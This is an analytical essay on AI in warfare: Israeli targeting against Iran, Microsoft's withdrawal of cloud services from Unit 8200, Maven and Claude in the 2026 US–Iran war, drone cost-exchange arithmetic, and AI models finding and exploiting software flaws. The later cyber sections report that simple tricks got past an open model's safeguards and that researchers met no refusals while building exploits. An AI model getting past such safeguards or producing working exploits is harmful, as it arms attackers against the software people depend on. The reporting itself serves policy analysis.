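On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, generals and scientists. The Associated Press spoke to ten current and former Israeli officials about the preparations, and its account appears in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). An intelligence officer who helped choose the targets said that Israel had used the latest AI since October 2024 to sift quickly through the data it had obtained. His task was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time.

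The rest of the account mostly describes older methods. The military and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had prepared for at least three years. Airstrikes in October 2024 had shown that Iran's air defences were weak. Mossad agents drove small armed drones into Iran and placed weapons close to its anti-aircraft missiles. Israel Hayom's *How Mossad managed to attack Iran from within* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of drones were smuggled in.

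ProPublica later found that commandos the Mossad had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries destroyed air defences in the first hours. Israeli operatives had identified the bedrooms where nuclear scientists slept. They also sent a fake message that called senior commanders to a meeting in a bunker, which Israeli jets then bombed.

American help mattered most against the hardest targets. On 22 June US bombers struck three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which lies too deep inside a mountain for Israel's bombs to reach. American forces also helped shoot down the missiles Iran fired at Israel.

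None of the officials put a figure on AI's share of the result. Israel's analysts had eight months to find the generals, and without AI they would probably have produced a shorter or less current list. Without the agents and the smuggled drones, Israeli pilots would have faced far more working air defences, and without the jets Israel could have hit only a fraction of the list. AI saved time, which mattered more in Gaza, where the army wanted thousands of new targets during the fighting, than in Iran, where it had years to choose a much smaller number.

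### Microsoft's withdrawal

Israel wrote its own targeting programs but relied on American companies for much of its storage and general-purpose AI. The Associated Press found that the military used American-made models to sort intelligence in Gaza and Lebanon. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who ran the army's computing centre, publicly confirmed that the army was using civilian cloud and AI services in the war. Her slides showed the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

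On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Officers described the aim as "a million calls an hour", according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. It examined its own accounts, documents and emails, but did not open the military's files because it promises its customers privacy. The records it examined supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

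On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some subscriptions held by Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said this was because Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the Guardian's article and about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, according to the Guardian report that IMI (2025) quotes. The collection was as large as 8,000 terabytes. Moving that much in a week would take a steady 106 gigabits per second, so the unit must have had a lot of storage ready or found it very quickly. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the military confirmed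 this.

When Canada stopped selling Turkey cameras for its drones, Turkey needed about a year to bring its own into service. Unit 8200 replaced Microsoft's cloud storage much more easily because several companies sell such storage and a newspaper had given the unit warning. If Microsoft had cut the service without notice, the unit might have lost access to its recordings in the middle of a war. The AI services may have been harder to replace than the storage, since analysts' software has to work with a particular company's tools, but nobody has reported how long replacing them took.

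Changing companies did not reduce Israel's reliance on the United States, because Amazon is also American. Israeli officials had worried about this kind of pressure when they negotiated Project Nimbus, the government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. They feared foreign courts might act against the companies over the occupied West Bank and Gaza, and obtained unusually strict controls in the contract, according to another Guardian extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

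A year later, in October 2026, the cut-off was reportedly complicating the American prosecution of a man from Gaza accused of joining the 7 October attack, because the case relies on six recordings whose authenticity the court must establish (The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*). Other countries may be affected too. When its inquiry ended in June 2026, Microsoft announced stricter human-rights checks on defence customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*).

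### Israel's own models and computing

Israel's armed forces seem to be ahead of its civilian government in building their own AI. Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for Haaretz, told NPR in March 2026 that Israel was probably well ahead of the United States in developing independent military AI (Michigan Public (2026)). He thought Israel wanted to avoid a clash like the one between the Trump administration and Anthropic over military use of the company's model Claude. This is one journalist's judgement about secret programmes, but it fits what else is known. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Israeli officials described a new classified AI platform for tracking Iranian leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

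Israel's defence ministry set up a centre for research on military AI and autonomy at the start of 2025 (Greenberg (2025), in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*). In September 2026 the army announced a branch for AI and autonomous warfare, which will oversee robotic systems on land, at sea and in the air (Swan (2026), in *Robotics wars*). Ukraine took a similar step in 2024, but only after its generals had seen what drones could do in two years of full-scale war.

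Israel's civilian AI effort started later and is much smaller than the government's ambitions for it. Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general, was appointed the government's first AI chief in October 2025. At a conference in November 2026, he warned that Israel could lose much of its sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years without a plan to control AI in its power, water and health systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* adds that Israel is behind in AI outside cybersecurity. Askal also set out a vision of a national AI model, a quantum computer and 100,000 specialised AI processors at the conference, according to the Israeli news site ערוץ 7's *ישראל נערכת לעידן חדש* (2026).

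Askal's directorate began with 120 million shekels (about $37 million at the time) and 20 positions. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 processors would cost $3 billion, about 80 times that budget, excluding buildings and electricity. Israel would also have to buy the best processors from American companies, under American export rules. In November 2026, *Israel built the Iron Dome*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, was still urging the government to fund a frontier model in the 2027 budget.

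A national frontier model may matter less to the Israeli army than domestic computing power and the electricity to run it. The Gospel and Lavender are special-purpose programs from 2021 or earlier and predate the current generation of general models. The army could translate and summarise intercepted calls by running an open-weight model on its own machines, without being subject to any company's terms of service. Doing this for a whole population's calls would take a lot of computing power in Israel, which Unit 8200 lacked in 2022.

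Israel has widened its lead over its neighbours in finding targets, most clearly over Hamas, although agents and aircraft did more than AI to beat Iran in June 2025. It may have kept pace with the great powers in military targeting software, but it still trails them in computing and frontier models. Its advantage over its neighbours therefore depends partly on what American companies are willing to sell it.

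## Iran against the United States and Israel in 2026

The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran lasted twelve days, and the United States joined only near the end. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, starting a war that has not ended. Iran has fought with cheap drones and ballistic missiles and has no frontier model. The United States has the world's best models and, as Gupta notes, had never before used them in a war on this scale. The war is the most direct test so far of what frontier AI does for a great power fighting a middle state.

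### Nine months of war

The dates up to August come from *Timeline* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency, and the December entry from ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz is the narrow passage through which tankers carry much of the Gulf's oil.

| 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 February | American and Israeli strikes kill Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases |
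| 3 March | An Iranian naval commander declares the Strait of Hormuz under Iran's full control |
| 8 April | The United States and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire |
| 12 April | President Trump announces a naval blockade |
| 18 June | The two governments sign a memorandum and begin 60 days of talks |
| 8 July | Both sides strike again, and Trump declares the ceasefire over |
| 17 August | The 60 days run out without a peace agreement |
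| Early December | Talks remain stalled, and both sides still exchange strikes, less intensely than in March |

According to *Tracking America's latest conflict* by Schogol, Clark and colleagues, 18 American service members have died. Thousands of people have died in the region, and by November the Pentagon had put its own costs at $48.3 billion.

### What the American models did

American commanders ran much of the bombing through the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. Before Maven, planning a strike meant moving information by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the process works with Maven. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video with a yellow box. An officer picks one, and the software compares nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and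 time to strike. The officer then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

Most of that needs no language model. Anthropic's Claude, the only frontier model on Maven's classified networks when the war began, ran on top of Maven. CSIS describes language models answering questions in ordinary English, searching documents and finding patterns across thousands of detections. Reports disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that linked Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be right, because the Post was describing the whole system.

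The American military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to fire (DefenseScoop).

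The strike totals are weak evidence of what the frontier model added. They average about 340 targets a day, while Israel averaged 429 a day in its first 35 days in Gaza with its own older software. Gaza is next to Israel's air bases and had almost no air defences, so the higher rate does not mean Israel's software was better. It does suggest that aircraft, bombs and distance limit the pace of a bombing campaign more than planning speed does. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but planning fifty times faster does not increase the number of bombers.

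The clearest gain may have been defensive. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command, said AI had cut the time for a threat warning to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A transport plane flying at 500 km/h covers about 170 km in 20 minutes, so the old warnings would often have arrived after the danger had passed or the missile had hit. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Conley's view that the tool saved many aircraft, which is a commander's testimony and not a measured comparison of losses.

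AI use spread well beyond targeting. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Technical staff working beside the military's transport planners built dozens of prototype apps during the war, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

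On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed between 156 and 175 people, depending on the count. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The military's target database still listed it as part of the base. An outdated database can cause that mistake without any AI, but Defense One argues that Maven moved targets through the process faster than people could check them.

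### One supplier, replaced within months

The Pentagon depended on Claude when it fell out with Anthropic, the model's maker. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk at about the time the war began. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that its users now had models from OpenAI and xAI (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on one model a mistake.

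Michael had a reason to play down the disruption, and he also said that connecting secure systems took a lot of work. Still, the United States changed its frontier model during a war, and every replacement came from an American company that wanted the contract. A middle state that lost access to Claude would be seeking help from the same few American companies, which are under the U.S. government.

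Even the Pentagon is short of computing power. James Mazol, a senior research official, said compute was one of the department's biggest challenges because it cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres. The department wants Congress to pay for government-owned data centres.

### What Iran hit

Iran could not stop American and Israeli aircraft from striking targets across the country, although it shot down an American F-15E fighter on 3 April and the United States lost more aircraft while rescuing the crew. Iran did far better on the attack. Xinhua reported that Iran attacked 85 American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait on 8 July, the same day the United States struck 80 targets in Iran. Bahrain and Kuwait are small, so the 85 sites probably include separate buildings on the same bases, and some of the attacks may have done no damage.

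Closing the Strait of Hormuz was Iran's largest success. In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) described the strait as effectively blockaded, with Iran striking the few tankers that still tried to pass. ABC News reports six incidents involving tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December, at least five of them attacks. Cheap drones suit a blockade because it can work even if most of them fail. Shipowners will keep tankers in port to avoid a small chance of losing them, so Iran needs only a few hits to keep hundreds of ships away.

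The Shahed-136, Iran's best-known one-way attack drone, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, which is enough to attack stationary targets such as an air base, a refinery or an anchored ship.

The US military ran short of targets even though it used software to find them. In July, Cooper told Washington that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Israel's air force used to have the same problem in Gaza, and AI was supposed to solve it. Iran was still firing in December, so the remaining targets were probably hard to list, such as a drone launcher that comes out of a garage for ten minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

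### Data centres under fire

Iranian drones also hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran declared that it could lawfully attack 18 technology firms, among them Palantir, Google and Nvidia, because they had contributed to military action against it. Gupta thinks this claim is legally arguable. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven of the companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

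A data centre is an easy target because it cannot move and its location is widely known. A Shahed drone costs roughly as much as one of the thousands of AI processors that may be inside. The strikes probably did not slow American targeting, though, because Maven runs on classified networks and not on the commercial cloud that serves customers in the Gulf.

Middle states that rent computing power abroad or invite foreign companies to build data centers at home are more exposed. Until 2026, their main worry was that Washington or a company might cut them off. Iran added the possibility that a third country would bomb the data centers in a conflict that did not involve these states.

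### The price of a hit

Horowitz puts the price of a drone in the Red Sea at $20,000 to $50,000 and the price of a naval interceptor missile at $2 million. These prices are a fair guide here because the Houthis' drones are largely Iranian designs. The example below uses $35,000 for a drone.

Suppose Iran launches N drones and the defender shoots each one down with probability p. On average N(1 − p) get through. If a drone costs c and every drone that gets through hits something, each hit costs the attacker c/(1 − p).

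The defender can raise p by firing again. These figures assume that each missile has an 80 percent chance of hitting and that the crew fires another only after seeing a miss, which it usually has time to do against a slow drone. A drone survives two missiles only if both miss, so p is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. The table shows a raid of 100 drones, which costs the attacker $3.5 million in every case.

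| Missiles allowed per drone | p | Drones that get through | Attacker's cost per hit | Missiles fired | Defender's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | $35,000 | 0 | $0 |
| One | 80% | 20 | $175,000 | 100 | $200 million |
| Up to two | 96% | 4 | $875,000 | 120 | $240 million |
| Up to three | 99.2% | 0.8 | $4.4 million | 124 | $248 million |

Firing up to three interceptors instead of one makes each hit 25 times as expensive for the attacker and uses only a quarter more interceptors, so a well-stocked defender should fire again after a miss. But the defender spends 57 to 71 times as much as the attacker in either case. If it fires only one interceptor, a hit costs the attacker less than that interceptor unless the interceptor's chance of success, p, exceeds 98 percent.

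As in the Red Sea, the number of missiles the defender has matters more than what they cost. Suppose Iran sends 1,000 drones over ten days at a total cost of $35 million. A defender with 1,200 missiles and up to two tries per drone stops all but 40. A defender with 600 missiles runs out halfway, and 520 drones get through. The attacker's cost per hit falls from $875,000 to about $67,000, even though the missiles are equally effective in both cases.

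Cheaper interceptors greatly reduce the defender's costs. Assume an interceptor costs $30,000 and hits 60 percent of the time, and the defender can make up to four tries at each drone. Then p is 97.4 percent, and the defender uses about 162 interceptors per 100 drones, at a cost of $4.9 million. The defender stops more drones than with two tries of the expensive missile and spends 1.4 times as much as the attacker. The $240 million from the table would buy 8,000 of these interceptors, enough for almost 5,000 drones.

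Both calculations make the defense look stronger than it is. Interceptors cannot engage a drone that no radar detects, so if 5 percent of drones go undetected, p cannot exceed 95 percent however many interceptors the defender has. Cheap interceptors also have short ranges, so the defender must put them near everything it wants to protect, while the attacker can choose one place to strike. They also cannot stop ballistic missiles, which Iran fired in the same raids. Cheap interceptors are best used against drones, so that the defender can save its expensive missiles for ballistic missiles.

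### The American Shahed

The United States also copied Iran's Shahed-136 drone. Its version, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), is a one-way attack drone that reportedly costs about $35,000. Central Command announced the first LUCAS squadron in December 2025 and the drone's first use in combat at the start of this war. The United States has the world's richest military, but it took about three years to field LUCAS after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022.

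Horowitz and Kahn predicted that powerful states could also have cheap mass if they paid for it, and LUCAS supports this. The formula above suggests that cheap mass may even be worth more to them, because the side that controls the air gets far more hits for the same money. If American aircraft had already wrecked most of Iran's air defences, so that Iran shot down only one LUCAS in five, each hit would cost about $44,000. The same kind of drone, bought by Iran at the same price and facing defences that stop 96 percent of them, costs $875,000 per hit, or 20 times as much.

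LUCAS makes attacking cheaper for the United States, which was already good at it, but does nothing to stop the drones flying towards American bases and tankers.

### Who can see the war

During the war, the American satellite imagery company Planet Labs announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. Gupta, citing Bloomberg, writes that the company did so at the White House's request and would release images only case by case, for instance for urgent needs or in the public interest.

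Researchers used satellite images to check what India and Pakistan claimed to have hit in May 2025. Without such images, outsiders find it harder to test either side's claims about this war, including Iran's figure of 85 sites and America's of 13,000 targets. A middle state that buys its images from an American company also loses its own satellite view of a war next door.

The restriction has limits because Chinese companies also sell satellite images, and the White House cannot give them orders. The White House also did not need to force Planet Labs to comply, so the episode is better evidence of an American company's willingness to cooperate with its government than of any legal power to deny other states satellite images.

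### Flattening or concentration

Those who expect cheap weapons to even out military power can point to how the war has gone since April. Iran had no frontier AI, yet it made the war too damaging for the United States, the leading AI power, to win. It lost its leader on the first day and had more than 13,000 targets struck in under six weeks, but it still attacks American forces and shipping. The June memorandum met few of Washington's original aims, as American newspapers immediately pointed out, according to an AFP report in Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). Iran then reportedly rejected an American ceasefire proposal on 23 July. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that Iran was by then pursuing its own objectives and not merely retaliating. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeat in the November elections.

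Much of that strength, though, came from geography and from the missiles Iran had been building since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Few middle states border a strait that carries so much of the world's oil. States have also survived bombing campaigns without drones, as North Vietnam did.

The argument that AI concentrates military power starts from how unequal the exchange was. The United States and Israel killed the head of a government of some 90 million people within hours, while Iran could not strike the American mainland. The United States also replaced its main AI supplier in the middle of the war, copied its enemy's best weapon and limited what outsiders could see. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, described "a have, have-not world" in a speech reported by Al-Monitor (2026), and Iran's neighbours are joining the haves with American permission. The Washington Institute notes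 that Central Command has reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets, and has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

But most of that inequality comes from stealth bombers, tankers and decades of practice, all of which the United States had before Claude existed. Frontier models made a strong air force faster in the war, but there is little sign that they made Iran any easier to defeat, because the hard parts were finding launchers that nobody had listed and persuading a government to give in. That could change if later models become good at finding hidden, moving targets, which would threaten Iran's drone force directly.

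Iran used cheap weapons and geography to narrow the gap with the United States in one respect, its ability to make a war near its own coast expensive. The United States can still do far more damage to Iran's territory than Iran can do to American territory, and American AI has probably widened that gap a little. Iran has shown that it can hit bases, ships and data centres in the Gulf, but it has fallen further behind Israel, and the Gulf states are now getting American tools that Iran cannot buy.

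## Claude Mythos and the spread of AI hacking ability

In the war with Iran, frontier models sped up planning, but the strikes still required aircraft and bombs. In hacking, a model can do much of the skilled work itself, so access to the best one may directly change how well a state can attack its enemies and defend itself against them.

### Why software flaws were scarce

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers never intended, such as crash, reveal files or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the program's makers do not know about and so have had zero days to fix. Ministries, banks and armies around the world run the same few operating systems and browsers, so one zero-day can work against many of them.

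Finding a flaw in popular software used to take rare skill. Testers removed the easy mistakes long ago, and those that remain often involve several conditions that look harmless on their own. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FFmpeg, which handles video for nearly every large online service. A change to its code in 2010 created a flaw that every human reviewer and automatic testing tool missed for 16 years.

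Writing an exploit is harder still, because an attacker may need to combine several flaws to get through a modern system's layers of protection. Few people can do this, and they are expensive. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, advertised prices of $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Great powers and Israel could afford to employ many such people, but most other middle states could not.

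### What Mythos Preview did in tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first let only about 50 organisations use it. In Anthropic's own tests, staff gave the model a program's source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked it to find a flaw. They ran many copies at once, had another copy check each report, and passed the most serious findings to human experts.

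Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a working attack before going home, and had one the next morning.

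The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coding, reasoning and ability to work alone. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough general model will also produce one that is skilled at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

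Anthropic was testing its own product, and it could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99 percent of them were still unfixed. Outside experts it hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. In one of its failures, the model found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers separate but could not build a working exploit for it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results of independent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model succeeded in 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network for models to attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed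 an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it completed a second simulation, of an industrial site, which the April version had failed to complete (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders. AISI's simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but drew no conclusion about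 well-defended ones.

### Ten thousand flaws and few repairs

The first users of Claude Mythos joined Project Glasswing, a programme that gave companies and maintainers of important software a chance to repair it before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 400 flaws of that severity in its own systems.

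Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. By 22 May, experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 (62 percent) were real and serious. If that rate held for the full list, almost 3,900 of the flaws would be real and serious.

Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed 75, and some asked for fewer reports because they could not keep up. Most of the reports were recent, so the number of fixes was bound to rise. But maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a flaw that the model can find in hours, and users must then install the new version.

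American companies did most of this work, but everyone who runs the software benefits. Repairing a flaw in Firefox protects an Indian ministry as well as an American bank. It also takes the flaw away from any intelligence service that had been secretly using it, which may hurt a middle state with few exploits more than a great power with many.

### Prices a middle state can pay

The argument that AI evens out power in cyberspace is that a small team, on a budget most middle states could afford, can now do what once took a large agency. The best-documented cost for this kind of work comes from an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender, and HAWK's designers meant it to resist future quantum computers. The US standards agency was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two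 years of expert review.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges. One researcher, who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, supervised it, mostly by helping it organise its work. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Breaking the larger versions remained impractical, and no real system was at risk because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it.

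At that price, 50 such projects would cost as much as one of the BrahMos missiles that India fired at Pakistan. But the price covers only the last part of a longer effort. Two Dutch researchers had already made progress towards the same attack, and one of them, Daan van Gent, believes they were one modest step short. A human also reached similar results later that week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said finding the right direction was the harder part. The $100,000 also excludes salaries and any failed projects, and it bought time on a model that Anthropic let few outsiders use.

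A government that Anthropic has not approved to use Claude Mythos could use GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, released in August 2026. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI against six successive releases of Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users, and GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build a working exploit for each release. The exploits would have stolen files from the computer of any user who visited the attacker's page.

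| Result | Model | Running cost | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several dozen findings in OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Approved organisations |
| Stronger attack on HAWK | Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | Approved organisations |
| Exploits for six Firefox releases | GLM-5.3 | About $1,000 each, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing | Anyone |
| No exploit for Chrome | GLM-5.3 | About $100,000 | Anyone |

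The preparation cost matters less to a state than to a criminal, since a state can spread it over years of attacks. The failure against Chrome matters more. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Chrome as on Firefox and got nothing, though they think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, so a single server with eight high-end AI chips can run the model. Even a state short of chips because of American export controls could probably find enough for a small hacking unit, although searching thousands of programs for flaws at once would take many more.

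### Why the leaders may stay ahead

The opposing argument starts from American companies' hold on the best models. AISI saw the largest jumps in hacking ability in 2026 from two closed American models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)), but Anthropic chose which ones. Later that month, Washington's order showed that foreign access could end overnight.

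Having the best model first is particularly valuable in hacking because a flaw loses its value once everyone has fixed it. A government with a six-month lead can search widely used software for flaws before its rivals can, then use them to enter those rivals' networks. If it hides well, it can stay there after the flaws are fixed. The US government can also learn of new weaknesses before others do. Anthropic gave it early access to its cryptography results, though the company also told HAWK's designers in June, a month before publication.

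Money and chips add to the lead. In AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview got further the more computing it used, up to the limit AISI set. The writer Drew Breunig concluded that defenders must spend more on finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). If that holds, a middle state can perhaps outspend a poorer neighbour, but not the United States or China, which hold most of the world's AI computing power.

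Max Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* (2022), published well before AI models could do any of this, explains why many states have announced military cyber units but few have managed to use them. Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, argues that such a unit needs more than exploits. It also needs skilled people (the most important element, in his view), software tools, servers from which to launch and control attacks, and an organisation that can make them all work together under a legal and military chain of command.

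Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, shows what he means. Most researchers credit it to the United States and Israel. It used several zero-days, but its makers also had to know exactly how the Natanz plant controlled its centrifuges, and get the worm into a plant with no internet connection. Even if a model could have found the zero-days in a night, they would still have faced most of those problems.

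Smeets's argument is weaker than it was in 2022, because models now do some of the work that used to require people. AISI's 32-step simulation tested the patient work of moving through a network, and Mythos Preview sometimes completed every step. But the simulation didn't require an agent inside the target or secret knowledge of its equipment, and no defenders were trying to remove the model. A hacking unit with one experienced officer and a good model can probably now do the work of a much larger unit when attacking an ordinary company. Intelligence and access are still likely to decide the outcome of an attack on an air-defence network.

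### Six or seven months

How much the American lead matters depends on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index, was as good at hacking as closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, so the lead of closed models seems to be larger in hacking than in general ability.

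In July, before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven behind on long simulated attacks. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. In the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

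The gap may already be smaller in the narrower skill of building exploits. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, released four months earlier. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, but its finding fits that of Ament and colleagues, who met no refusals.

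The same lag in months leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubled every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). With a lag of six and a half months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's if the length doubles every eight months, and 2.6 times as long if it doubles every 4.7. The lag could therefore shrink in months while the difference in ability stayed the same or grew.

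Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks that these models have already ended the argument over whether to restrict Mythos (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). He is right that restrictions cannot keep a given level of ability scarce for long. But they can still keep the newest level scarce, and that is the level that matters to a government planning an operation against a well-defended rival.

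### What a state can do in the window

A state attacking with a six-month-old model can do well against targets that are slow to update, such as small ministries, hospitals, local power companies and armed groups. It can run the model on its own machines, so no foreign company can see its targets or close its account. It probably cannot break into a system whose owner has already used a stronger model to find and fix the flaws the older one would find. Its best chance is in the period between the release of a fix and its installation, which Ament and colleagues exploited.

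Open models have so far caused less visible harm than this suggests. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, who observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but it is not very strong, because spies do not announce their operations and victims rarely learn which model an intruder used.

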